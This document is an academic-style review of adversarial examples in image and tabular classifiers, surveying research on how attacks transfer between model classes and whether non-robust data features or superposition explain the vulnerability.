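Papernot and colleagues trained a convolutional network, logistic regression, a linear support vector machine, a decision tree and a 1-nearest-neighbour classifier on 50,000 MNIST digits. They attacked the network, the logistic regression and a smoothed version of the nearest-neighbour classifier with the fast gradient sign method at $\epsilon = 0.25$. They attacked the support vector machine by moving each digit straight towards the boundary of its class, and the tree by looking for a nearby leaf with a different label and changing the features tested on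 the path to it.

The decision tree misclassified between 47.20% and 89.29% of the adversarial examples, depending on which model they were built on, and the neural network misclassified between 0.82% and 38.27%. The support vector machine misclassified 91.43% of the examples built on logistic regression, and the decision tree misclassified 87.42% of them. Papernot and colleagues concluded that transfer is strong across machine learning techniques, though uneven.

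If the reported L1 sizes are shares of the largest possible change, most attacks changed each digit by the equivalent of turning 90 pixels from black to white, while the tree attack's changes were equivalent to turning about eight.

The network's low error is weak evidence of robustness. Its column includes the direct attack, so even with full access to the network, the one-step method fooled it on at most 38.27% of digits. At the same $\epsilon$, Goodfellow and colleagues had fooled a different network on 89.4%. A stronger attack might have changed the whole column.

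The tree's high error is also hard to interpret without a comparison to random noise, which might have caused many of the same errors. Most MNIST pixels are black, so a tree can have thresholds just above zero, and any change of 0.25 to a black pixel may cross one.

Papernot and colleagues also measured transfer within each class, using five models trained on separate sets of 10,000 digits. Examples transferred between logistic regression models at rates above 94% and between networks at rates of at least 49%. Transfer was weaker between trees, and they suggest this may be because trees have no gradient. A simpler explanation is that the tree attack makes small changes, and a tree trained on other digits will rarely have the same thresholds.

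An attacker without the target's training data can train a substitute by querying the target. Papernot and colleagues started with 100 digits, asked the target to label them, and trained a substitute $f$ on the answers. They then added a shifted copy of each digit,

$$x + \lambda\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x f_{y(x)}(x)\right),$$

where $y(x)$ is the target's label and $f_{y(x)}$ is the substitute's score for it. They labelled the copies with new queries, retrained the substitute and repeated the process. The set doubles each time, so three rounds take it to 800 digits.

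Altered digits made using a logistic regression substitute, with 800 queries and $\epsilon$ = 0.3, also fooled classifiers that Amazon and Google trained automatically from uploaded MNIST digits. Amazon's classifier misclassified 96.19% of the altered digits and Google's misclassified 88.94%, compared with about 8% of unaltered digits for each. Amazon's classifier was also logistic regression, so its result is transfer within a model class. Google had not disclosed its method.

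### Networks, trees and foundation models on tabular data

Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, compared nine models on three datasets: LCLD (credit applications), URL (phishing and legitimate web addresses) and WIDS (records of intensive-care patients). Five were neural networks designed for tables (RLN, STG, TabNet, TabTransformer and VIME), and two were tree ensembles (a random forest and XGBoost).

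The other two, TabPFNv2 and TabICL, are tabular foundation models, which are transformers pretrained on many artificial tables. For a new problem, the user supplies labelled rows as context, and the model labels new rows by comparing them with the labelled ones, without changing its weights.

The attack first runs a version of projected gradient descent that keeps each row valid, for example by preserving relations between features. It then runs a genetic search, which needs no gradient, for the smallest change that fools the model. Only the search works on the tree ensembles. Djilani and colleagues used a perturbation budget of 0.5 and measured recall, the share of truly positive cases that the model labels positive. The table gives recall in per cent, before and after a direct attack.

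| Model | LCLD | URL | WIDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLN | 68.1 / 0.0 | 94.4 / 10.6 | 77.5 / 60.9 |
| STG | 66.0 / 52.6 | 93.3 / 56.9 | 77.6 / 63.6 |
| TabNet | 67.5 / 0.3 | 93.4 / 9.1 | 79.7 / 5.5 |
| TabTransformer | 70.2 / 5.6 | 93.6 / 8.3 | 75.5 / 46.0 |
| VIME | 67.1 / 2.8 | 92.5 / 47.1 | 72.3 / 50.3 |
| Random forest | 64.6 / 27.5 | 95.9 / 48.3 | 49.3 / 11.0 |
| XGBoost | 67.9 / 10.3 | 97.4 / 16.3 | 80.4 / 35.7 |
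| TabPFNv2 | 59.6 / 9.2 | 97.0 / 25.4 | 70.5 / 30.8 |
| TabICL | 59.6 / 10.1 | 96.7 / 20.3 | 75.5 / 30.5 |

No class was consistently robust, and the networks differed from one another more than the classes did. These figures are upper bounds because a longer search can lower them. On URL, running the genetic search for 200 rounds instead of 50 more than halved the recall of both foundation models.

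The next table shows part of the transfer matrix for LCLD. Each row is a source and each column a target.

| Source | RLN | STG | Random forest | XGBoost | TabPFNv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered inputs | 68.1 | 66.0 | 64.6 | 67.9 | 59.6 |
| RLN | 0.0 | 63.7 | 7.8 | 11.8 | 19.9 |
| VIME | 7.6 | 62.1 | 6.5 | 10.2 | 9.9 |
| STG | 58.0 | 52.6 | 55.4 | 58.5 | 52.1 |
| Random forest | 40.3 | 63.8 | 27.5 | 42.1 | 34.6 |
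| XGBoost | 30.3 | 63.8 | 39.2 | 10.3 | 28.8 |
| TabPFNv2 | 24.7 | 65.0 | 30.8 | 32.7 | 9.2 |

Adversarial examples generated against RLN cut XGBoost's recall from 67.9% to 11.8%, almost as far as attacking XGBoost directly. Examples generated against XGBoost left RLN with 30.3% recall. The random forest did far worse on examples generated against RLN or VIME than under direct attack, so the direct attack must have missed many adversarial examples.

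Adversarial examples built on one tree ensemble fooled the other less often than examples built on RLN fooled either, so sharing a model class did not guarantee better transfer. The attacks may not have been equally strong, though. The genetic search used on the trees keeps changes small, while gradient steps tend to use more of the perturbation budget, so examples built on trees may have stayed closer to the original rows.

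STG resisted nearly all attacks. Examples built on other models never reduced its LCLD recall below 59.8%, and those built on STG itself reduced it to 52.6%. Examples built on STG also transferred poorly to other models, as expected, because most of them had not fooled STG itself. STG's resistance may come from its learned gates, which switch off some input features, so changing those features would have no effect. Djilani and colleagues did not test this explanation.

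Transfer was much weaker on WIDS. RLN's examples lowered XGBoost's recall from 80.4% to 70.7%, and XGBoost's examples lowered RLN's from 77.5% to 76.4%. This is partly because RLN's own direct attack was weak on WIDS. But some WIDS attacks did transfer. Examples built on TabNet cut the random forest's recall from 49.3% to 11.9%, close to the 11.0% under direct attack.

Attacks may transfer better between models when the dataset has fewer features. Against XGBoost, adversarial examples crafted on RLN were 97% as effective as the direct attack on LCLD (28 features), 50% on URL (63 features), and 22% on WIDS (186 features). With fewer features available, models have less opportunity to rely on different ones. Three datasets are too few to establish this pattern, and they differ in many other ways.

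Changing only the source model's data can also weaken transfer. When the source and target were both TabPFNv2 with the same LCLD rows as context, the attack left the target with 9.2% recall. When the source had a different sample of LCLD rows, recall was 32.6%, although the weights were identical. Examples made on VIME, a different network, left 9.9% recall, so VIME was a better source than TabPFNv2 with different rows.

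TabPFNv2 was a useful source for attacks on tree ensembles. Across two target ensembles and three datasets, adversarial examples built on TabPFNv2 did more damage than those built on the other tree ensemble in five of six cases. An attacker can also set up TabPFNv2 quickly, since it needs only labelled rows as context.

Djilani and colleagues tried to protect the foundation models by replacing rows of the context with adversarial versions while keeping the correct labels. This raised TabPFNv2's recall under direct attack to 41.2% on LCLD, 69.4% on URL and 51.5% on WIDS. Adversarially training the weights instead gave 12.0%, 31.2% and 31.1%.

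Recall alone can be a misleading measure of a defence, because a model that labels every case positive has 100% recall under any attack. After adversarial training, TabNet had 0% recall on unaltered LCLD inputs and 98.4% on WIDS, which suggests that it gave nearly every input within each dataset the same label. The foundation models' other scores on unaltered inputs hardly changed, so their gains are more credible.

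### Why attacks built on networks miss nearest neighbours

Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri attacked a 1-nearest-neighbour classifier for MNIST ones and sevens with adversarial examples built on two substitute models, a kernel classifier and a convolutional network. The substitutes agreed with the target almost equally often on unaltered test digits, 99.3% of the time for the kernel classifier and 99.1% for the network, but the examples built on the kernel classifier were more effective. Agreement on ordinary inputs is therefore a poor predictor of whether attacks will transfer.

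The altered digits show why. Attacks built on the kernel classifier added a faint horizontal stroke or a faint seven to a one. Attacks built on the network changed many pixels across the image, including some that are dark in both classes, and brightening those makes the digit less like either a one or a seven.

Suppose $a$ is a training example of the correct class and $b$ is one of the other class. A perturbation $\delta$ moves the input $x$ closer to $b$ than to $a$ when

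$$2\,\delta\cdot(b-a) > \|x-b\|^2 - \|x-a\|^2.$$

Only the component of $\delta$ in the direction from $a$ to $b$ affects which of the two is closer to $x + \delta$. If $x$ is at distance 5 from $a$ and 7 from $b$, and $a$ and $b$ are 8 apart, a perturbation of length 1.5 in that direction makes $x + \delta$ equally far from both. A perturbation whose cosine with that direction is 0.1 needs a length of 15.

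Khoury and Hadfield-Menell built adversarial examples against an adversarially trained MNIST network with an L-infinity budget of 0.5. The network's accuracy fell to 0%, while a nearest-neighbour classifier still labelled 78% of the examples correctly. But the exact worst-case accuracy of 1-nearest-neighbour on MNIST is only 72.9% even at a budget of 0.1, so the 78% reflects how poorly suited these examples were to attacking the nearest-neighbour classifier.

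Khoury and Hadfield-Menell built adversarial examples against a nearest-neighbour classifier that fooled it but not the network. They suggested combining the two models because their errors differ. Papernot and colleagues had earlier tried a vote among all five of their classifiers, which misclassified up to 44.14% of examples built against a single member. An attacker who targets the whole group could presumably raise that rate.

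### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

Mahmood and colleagues reduced all 15 of their image models to 0% accuracy with a gradient attack, but found that adversarial examples did not readily transfer between convolutional networks and vision transformers. The two classes can thus be equally vulnerable to direct attacks without sharing most of their adversarial examples. One possible reason is that the standard transformer is less sensitive to high-frequency changes, but this would explain only why attacks built on convolutional networks fail against it, not the reverse.

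An ensemble of the two classes was much harder to fool without access to the models, but a white-box attack that blended the gradients of both kinds of model defeated it. Weak transfer protected the ensemble only while the attacker couldn't attack both members together. Transfer depends on the attack as well as the models, since a method designed to find perturbations that work on several architectures may transfer better than ordinary gradient steps.

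### From ReLU networks to linear classifiers

Charles, Rosenberg and Papailiopoulos proved in *A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions* (2018) that some attacks must transfer. They call $v$ an adversarial direction at an input if moving far enough along $v$, with no limit on the distance, changes the label.

For linear classifiers, the direction comes from the support vector machine that separates the training examples with the widest margin. Its weights are $w^* = \sum_i \alpha_i y_i x_i$, where $\alpha_i \geq 0$ and $\sum_i \alpha_i y_i = 0$. If another linear classifier with weights $w$ and constant $b$ also labels every training example correctly, then

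$$w\cdot w^* = \sum_i \alpha_i\, y_i\,(w\cdot x_i + b) > 0.$$

Moving an input along $w^*$ therefore also raises the other classifier's score, and moving it the opposite way lowers that score. Charles and colleagues extend this to classifiers that make some errors and were trained on separate samples of the same data.

Their result for networks covers two-layer ReLU networks whose output weights are all nonnegative. Such a network's score is a sum of convex functions, so the region it labels −1 is convex, meaning that the line segment between any two points in the region stays inside it. Take a training example $p$ labelled −1 and another, $q$, labelled +1, and let $v = q - p$. Moving any input labelled −1 far enough along $v$ takes it out of the region. If some input could be moved along $v$ forever without leaving, convexity would imply the same for $p$, which is impossible because $p +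 v = q$ is outside the region.

The same $v$ therefore works on every network of this form that labels $p$ and $q$ correctly. It also works on every linear classifier that labels them correctly, because the region a linear classifier labels −1 is convex too.

Attacks need not pass the other way. Suppose $(0, 0)$ has label −1, and $(1, 3)$ and $(1, -3)$ have label +1. The linear classifier with the widest margin uses only the first coordinate, so its attack on $(0, 0)$ moves along $(1, 0)$. A ReLU network can label these examples correctly with the score

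$$\max(0, x_2 - 1) + \max(0, -x_2 - 1)$$

and a threshold of 1. It ignores the first coordinate, so the linear attack never changes its answer. Moving from $(0, 0)$ along $(1, 3)$ eventually fools both.

The theorem does not cover small perturbations, and for networks it covers only one of the two labels. Charles and colleagues therefore ran an experiment with 50 convolutional networks and 50 linear support vector machines, each trained on 10,000 random MNIST digits. They compared adversarial examples with random perturbations of the same L-infinity size. Examples built on networks fooled the linear models much more often than random perturbations did, but examples built on linear models fooled the networks only slightly more often.

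This asymmetry fits poorly with the linearity hypothesis. If networks failed because they behave like linear classifiers with similar weights, attacks on linear models should transfer to them. Charles and colleagues ask whether attacks generally transfer more easily from complex models to simpler ones. The tabular results don't settle this question, since XGBoost can represent very complicated boundaries, but attacks made on it transferred less well than attacks made on RLN.

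### Closeness of decision boundaries

Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues studied the geometry behind transfer in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) by counting the perpendicular directions that fool a model at a single input. Suppose a perturbation fools the model only if it has at least a share $\alpha$ of the best direction's effect. If the score is roughly linear, at most $1/\alpha^2$ perpendicular directions can qualify, because the squares of their shares add up to at most 1.

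With an L2 budget of 5 on MNIST, they found an average of 44 such directions on a fully connected network, and 25 of these also fooled a deeper one. Between two convolutional networks, only 2 of 15 transferred. The counts depend heavily on the budget. If the boundary is at distance 1, a budget of 5 gives $\alpha$ = 0.2 and up to 25 directions, while a budget of 2 gives up to four.

Tramèr and colleagues also measured the distance between the decision boundaries of logistic regression, a support vector machine and a neural network. When they moved from a test digit in a fixed direction, the gap between two models' boundaries was usually smaller than the distance from the digit to the first boundary. A perturbation only somewhat larger than needed to fool the source model would therefore fool the target too. The gaps were much larger, however, for examples built on the support vector machine.

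Adversarial training increased the gap between two networks' decision boundaries, measured in the direction of the attack, from 0.32 to 0.63. The source network's boundary was 1.64 from the input, so a perturbation of about 2.3 was typically enough to cross both boundaries, well within the budget of 5. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had resisted attacks from an ordinary network much better, but at a much smaller budget.

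### An attack without a source model

The difference between the average inputs of two classes gives a direction that depends only on the data. Tramèr and colleagues shifted MNIST threes and sevens an L2 distance of 4 along this direction, each towards the other class. The table gives accuracy on the original and shifted digits.

| Model | Original | Shifted |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2% | 39% |
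| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% |
| Fully connected network | 99.3% | 43% |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 76% |

They also proved a sufficient condition for this attack to work, treating each model as a set of computed features followed by a linear classifier. The attack fools the model on some inputs if the final weights point roughly along the difference between the class averages in feature space, and if shifting the input moves the features mostly in that direction. All the models in the table except the convolutional network met the condition on the features.

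Because the attacker used no model, this directly supports a data-level explanation, but only for large perturbations. An L2 change of 4 is several times what a direct attack on an ordinary MNIST network needs, and the convolutional network still classified three-quarters of the shifted digits correctly.

### A case where attacks do not transfer

Two accurate models can also be vulnerable to different adversarial examples. Tramèr and colleagues trained a linear and a quadratic model on MNIST threes and sevens, and more than 60% of adversarial examples transferred between them at an L2 budget of 4. They then altered two central pixels in every image so that the pixels had opposite signs in threes and the same sign in sevens.

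Neither pixel alone predicts the class, so a linear model can't use the pattern. A quadratic model can multiply the two values, and the sign of the product identifies the digit perfectly. After training on these images, both models were still vulnerable to small perturbations, but attacks no longer transferred between them. Ordinary gradient attacks fooled the linear model, and changing the sign of the product fooled the quadratic one.

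This counterexample shows that adversarial examples need not transfer between two accurate, non-robust models. Transfer depends on whether the models rely on the same patterns, such as non-robust features, and a model's form can determine which patterns it can use. Although the two models in the counterexample had different weaknesses, an attacker could still fool both by adding the two perturbations together.

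## Experiments that vary the data or the architecture alone

A random forest and a convolutional network trained on the same digits differ in form, training, accuracy and learned patterns. If one is more robust, any of these differences could be the reason. Singh and colleagues matched their networks more closely by replacing attention with convolution and keeping the training recipe, but the two networks could still learn different patterns from the same photographs. To separate the causes, an experimenter has to change one and hold the others fixed.

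### Changing the data but not the training

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number. With labels $y = \pm 1$, and $f$ scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robust if it still does after the attacker has chosen the worst perturbation:

$$\mathbb{E}[y f(x)] \geq \rho > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{\delta}\, y f(x+\delta)\right] \geq \gamma > 0.$$

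A useful non-robust feature satisfies the first condition but not the second.

They rebuilt CIFAR-10 to contain mainly robust features. For each training image $x$, they took another training image at random and adjusted its pixels until an adversarially trained ResNet-50 gave it nearly the same representation as $x$. They gave the resulting image the label of $x$. Patterns that the robust network does not use should then have no relation to the label. They trained a new network on these images without adversarial training. The table gives percentage accuracy on the original test images.

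| Training method and data | Unaltered | L2, 0.25 | L2, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.3 | 4.5 | 0.0 |
| Ordinary, images rebuilt with an ordinary network | 87.7 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Ordinary, images rebuilt with a robust network | 85.4 | 48.2 | 21.9 |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.8 | 82.5 | 70.9 |

Changing only the data raised accuracy at a budget of 0.25 from 4.5% to 48.2%, so ordinary training does not have to produce a completely fragile network. The result also held when the new network had a different architecture from the one used to rebuild the images. Adversarial training still played a part, because it determined which patterns the rebuilt images kept.

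*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* reports that networks trained on the robust-feature images of Ilyas and colleagues have only limited robustness to AutoAttack in the L-infinity norm. Some of that weakness may come from the change of norm, since Ilyas and colleagues selected the robust features with L2 attacks.

### Training on mislabelled images

The best-known experiment by Ilyas and colleagues keeps only the perturbations informative:

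1. Train an ordinary network on correctly labelled images.
2. Choose a target class for each training image, either at random or by a fixed rule, such as the next class in the list.
3. Perturb the image until the network assigns it to the target class. The L2 budget was 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and 3 on Restricted ImageNet.
4. Label the perturbed image with the target class, so that it looks mislabelled to a person.
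5. Train a new network from scratch on these images only.
6. Test it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

| Training data | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The test is harder when the targets are fixed. Every dog in the CIFAR-10 training set, for example, had the label "frog". A network that learned only from what people can see would call clean dogs frogs and get almost everything wrong. Instead, the network trained on these labels gave the correct label 43.7% of the time and the shifted one 16.2% of the time. When Ilyas and colleagues built the perturbations on an adversarially trained network, the result reversed, with 5.8% correct labels and 65.5% shifted ones.

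The perturbations must therefore contain patterns that also help to classify clean photographs. With random targets, some of these patterns may be faint versions of robust features. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, attributes at least 23.5 percentage points of an 88% accuracy to them. With fixed targets, these faint features would have to outweigh the image's visible content.

In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) trained a model on unperturbed images that were all mislabelled, and it still generalized to the original test set. He therefore sees the experiment of Ilyas and colleagues as a special case of learning from another model's errors. An error can be informative because a cat that a model labels "dog" presumably has something doglike about it. Ilyas and colleagues, however, chose their target labels without using the network's predictions, so the information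 had to be in the altered pixels.

Ilyas and colleagues then held the data fixed and varied the architecture, training five kinds of neural network on the fixed-target images made with a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned more from these images were also, when trained normally, fooled more often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples. This would be expected if attacks transfer through shared non-robust features. With only five architectures, though, the pattern could also reflect a general similarity to ResNet-50.

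### Adversarial examples that teach nothing

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, looked for perturbations that fool one network and no others. He trained a ResNet-18, $f$, and ten more networks $f_i$ of the same design from different starting weights. For an image with correct label $y$ and target $t$, his attack minimizes

$$L(f, x, t) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i, x, y).$$

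The first term pushes $f$ towards the target, and the second keeps the other ten networks correct. He tested the results on freshly trained networks, then repeated the mislabelling experiment with fixed targets. The last two columns of the table show how often a network trained on the perturbed images gave clean test images their correct label or the shifted one.

| Attack | Fools $f$ | Transfers to a new network | Correct label | Shifted label |
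|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent, L-infinity | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's attack, L-infinity | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Projected gradient descent, L2 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's attack, L2 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Nakkiran's perturbations almost never transferred, and a new network trained on the perturbed images learned nothing about the correct labels. In *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), the original team accepted the result and pointed out that it strengthens the link between transfer and learning. They had never claimed that non-robust features were the only cause of adversarial examples.

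They also argued that ordinary attacks add more than a trace of the target class, because their network's predictions had matched the perturbations more often than the visible content. Nakkiran's results support this for L2 but not for L-infinity, where a network trained on examples from projected gradient descent predicted more shifted labels than correct ones.

The two sets of results are compatible. An attacker can fool an ordinary network through patterns that other networks also use, or through quirks of its own weights, and within Nakkiran's budgets the quirks were enough for nearly every image. Cleaning the data or removing the quirks alone would therefore not necessarily make a network robust. The experiments don't show how much each route contributes to vulnerability, because an attack needs only one to succeed.

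### Why a network can learn from perturbations

Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, give a mathematical explanation for the two-class case. Under their assumptions, the trained network has a linear decision boundary whose weight vector is a weighted sum of the training images, $w = \sum_k \lambda_k y_k x_k$, where every $\lambda_k$ is positive. The strongest L2 perturbation of image $x_n$ towards the target $t_n = \pm 1$ is $\epsilon\, t_n w/\|w\|_2$. This perturbation therefore combines all the training images, although it looks like noise.

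A second network trained on the perturbed images combines them in the same way, with its own positive coefficients $\mu_n$:

$$\sum_n \mu_n t_n\left(x_n + \epsilon\, t_n\frac{w}{\|w\|_2}\right) = \sum_n \mu_n t_n x_n + \epsilon\left(\sum_n \mu_n\right)\frac{w}{\|w\|_2}.$$

The target disappears from the last term because $t_n^2 = 1$, so every perturbation pushes the new network towards the old one's weights. The visible content is paired with random labels, so its contributions mostly cancel across images. With 10,000 equally weighted images, their average is about 1/100 of a single image's contribution, while the average contribution of the perturbations does not shrink.

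The proof requires a network with one hidden layer and training images nearly perpendicular to one another. It also limits the perturbation to a length of order $\sqrt{d/N}$ for $N$ images with $d$ values each. Ignoring the constant, this length is about 0.25 for CIFAR-10, compared with the 0.5 that Ilyas and colleagues used.

A later paper by the same researchers, *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2024), removes both restrictions, covering any data distribution and any budget. It also gives more weight to training images that resemble the perturbed one. For inputs far enough from the decision boundary, and under a further condition on how they correlate with the training images, the new network predicts the same class as the original. The theorem requires a hidden layer whose width grows with the square of the number of input values,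 which keeps the network in the lazy regime. It also covers only blends of whole images, not the more abstract features that deep networks learn.

Experiments in the earlier paper by Kumano and colleagues extend the effect to other norms. The table gives percentage accuracy on clean test images.

| Perturbed training data | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2, random targets | 92.9 | 54.8 | 77.1 |
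| L2, fixed targets | 38.4 | 25.1 | 42.8 |
| L-infinity, fixed targets | 10.3 | 22.9 | 51.5 |
| L0, random targets | 28.4 | 10.5 | 54.9 |
| L2, added to random noise instead of images | 27.9 | 30.2 | 10.2 |

Another of their experiments limits what such results can prove. They trained a network on random inputs with random labels, which contain no pattern that generalizes to new data. A second network, trained only on noise with perturbations from the first, classified the original random inputs almost perfectly. Perturbations can therefore carry whatever the source network has memorized. The CIFAR-10 result is evidence about the data because the test images were new to both networks.

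The usefulness of non-robust features also seems to depend partly on the training objective. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* used an ordinary network to rebuild images from Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs. Supervised training on the rebuilt images reached 64.5% of its accuracy on natural images. Contrastive learning, which learns without labels by matching altered copies of the same image, reached 7.4%, and a diffusion model reached 14.1%. When a robust network rebuilt the images, all three methods reached at least 77% of their accuracy on natural images. Supervised training had an advantage in the first comparison because an ordinary supervised network had selected the non-robust patterns.

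### Features packed into too few dimensions

A rival explanation places the cause inside the network. A layer with 20 units can represent 100 features if it gives each one a direction and lets the directions overlap, an arrangement called superposition. Reading off feature $j$ then gives

$$a_j + \sum_{i\neq j} a_i\, (v_i\cdot v_j),$$

where $a_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ and $v_i$ its direction, with length 1. The sum is interference. It stays small on ordinary inputs, where few features are active at once, but an attacker can change many features together.

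With 100 features spread evenly over 20 dimensions, two feature directions overlap by about 0.2 on average. Changing every feature except $j$ by 0.05, with the right signs, moves the reading of feature $j$ by 99 × 0.2 × 0.05, or about 1. The L2 length of that change is about 0.5, half of what it would take to move the reading by 1 by changing feature $j$ itself.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) found that small networks became more vulnerable as they packed in more features per dimension, but was cautious about extending this explanation to real models. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) suggested that superposition may be the primary cause of adversarial vulnerability.

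Gorton and Lewis trained networks to compress 100 features into 20 units and reconstruct them. Making the features active less often increased superposition, and with it the reconstruction error that an attack could cause, except for a dip in vulnerability when the network arranged features in opposite pairs. Changing how often features are active also changes the data, although they argue that this should have made the networks look more robust, not less. Adversarial training, in turn, reduced superposition. The resulting networks were often more robust than their remaining superposition would predict, so the amount of overlap cannot fully explain vulnerability.

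Nobody can directly set the amount of superposition in a large network, so Gorton and Lewis used a proxy for ResNet-18. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs a layer's activations from a few features at a time, which should be harder when more features overlap. Reconstruction was better for adversarially trained networks, suggesting that they had less superposition. Gorton and Lewis could think of no explanation other than superposition causing adversarial vulnerability, but the theory of non-robust features offers one. If adversarial training makes a network discard non-robust features, the network has fewer features to represent, and superposition falls as a side effect.

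Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, controlled the bottleneck directly. In their artificial task, the network receives evidence for several classes and must identify the class with the most, so the correct label can be recalculated after any perturbation. If four classes share two hidden dimensions, with classes 1 and 3 at opposite ends of one axis and classes 2 and 4 at opposite ends of the other, the scores for classes 1 and 2 are $x_1 - x_3$ and $x_2 - x_4$.

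For the input (0.6, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1), these scores are 0.5 and 0.3. Moving every value by slightly more than 0.05 gives about (0.55, 0.45, 0.15, 0.05). Class 2 now has the higher score, although class 1 still has the most evidence. A network with four hidden dimensions could read each value separately. It would have no adversarial examples on this task, because any change that altered its answer would also change the correct label.

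In the trained networks, projected gradient descent found perturbations that closely matched the ones predicted from the overlaps, with cosines of 0.92 to 0.97. That match is weak evidence for the theory, because these networks were linear and the gradient of a linear model already points in the best direction for an attack. The transfer of attacks between networks is more informative. It rose from 5% to 98% as the networks' arrangements of features became more alike. Attacks on vision transformers with a built-in bottleneck also had the predicted structure.

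Stevinson and colleagues describe superposition as sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary. Logistic regression, for example, is vulnerable even though it has no hidden layers, and so no internal representation in which features could be packed. Its single score doesn't count as superposition either, because superposition requires that the separate features remain recoverable, which is impossible from one number. The theory therefore doesn't predict the 99% error of logistic regression on threes and sevens, or the fragility of nearest neighbours and trees. Superposition may explain part of the vulnerability of neural networks, but it can't be the cause that all model classes share.

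### From shared vulnerability to a shared cause

Many people infer a common cause from the fact that different models fail alike. *ironing out the squiggles*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares networks to hastily written programs, which would be unlikely to share the same bugs. Applied to model classes, the argument runs as follows:

1. Several model classes trained on the same data are all vulnerable.
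2. They have nothing relevant in common except the data.
3. Their vulnerability is a single effect, so it has a single cause.
4. The cause must therefore be in the data.

The second premise is doubtful because most of these models also share a training objective. Nearest neighbour is a useful exception because it has none. The transfer of adversarial examples between models supports the third premise, since models that err on the same altered inputs probably use some of the same patterns. But Nakkiran's non-transferring attacks show that a network can also have adversarial examples that don't fool other models.

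Artificial problems in which the cause of vulnerability is known show that the third premise can fail. The narrow hidden layer causes the vulnerability in the four-class example, while the data cause it in the construction by Tsipras and colleagues, because any highly accurate classifier must use the weak features.

Nakkiran built a classification problem in which overfitting causes the vulnerability. Each image is all black or all white, with pixel values near −1 or 1, noise of up to 0.1 per pixel and a 10% chance of a wrong label. A classifier that checks whether the average pixel is above zero withstands any L-infinity perturbation below 0.9. Yet a ResNet-18 trained on 10,000 such images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels changed its prediction on almost every test image after a perturbation of 0.01. Training for only one pass through the data produced a robust network. Low robust accuracy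 alone is therefore not enough to determine which of these three problems needs a wider layer, different data or shorter training.

The same black and white images also show that wrong labels can affect model classes differently. The wrong labels barely affect a classifier that compares an image with the two class averages. They pull the averages only slightly closer together, and the classifier stays robust to changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. A 1-nearest-neighbour classifier, however, reproduces the wrong labels. Each test image has correctly and wrongly labelled training images at almost the same distance, so by a rough calculation, changing each pixel by about 0.001 is enough to make a wrongly labelled one the nearest.

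Neither equal nor unequal robustness across model classes therefore shows whether the data is a cause. A more direct test would be to train other model classes on the rebuilt images of Ilyas and colleagues. If standard training on these images made tree ensembles more robust, that would be evidence that non-robust features contribute to their fragility too. If the ensembles stayed just as fragile, the way training sets the trees' thresholds would be a more likely cause.
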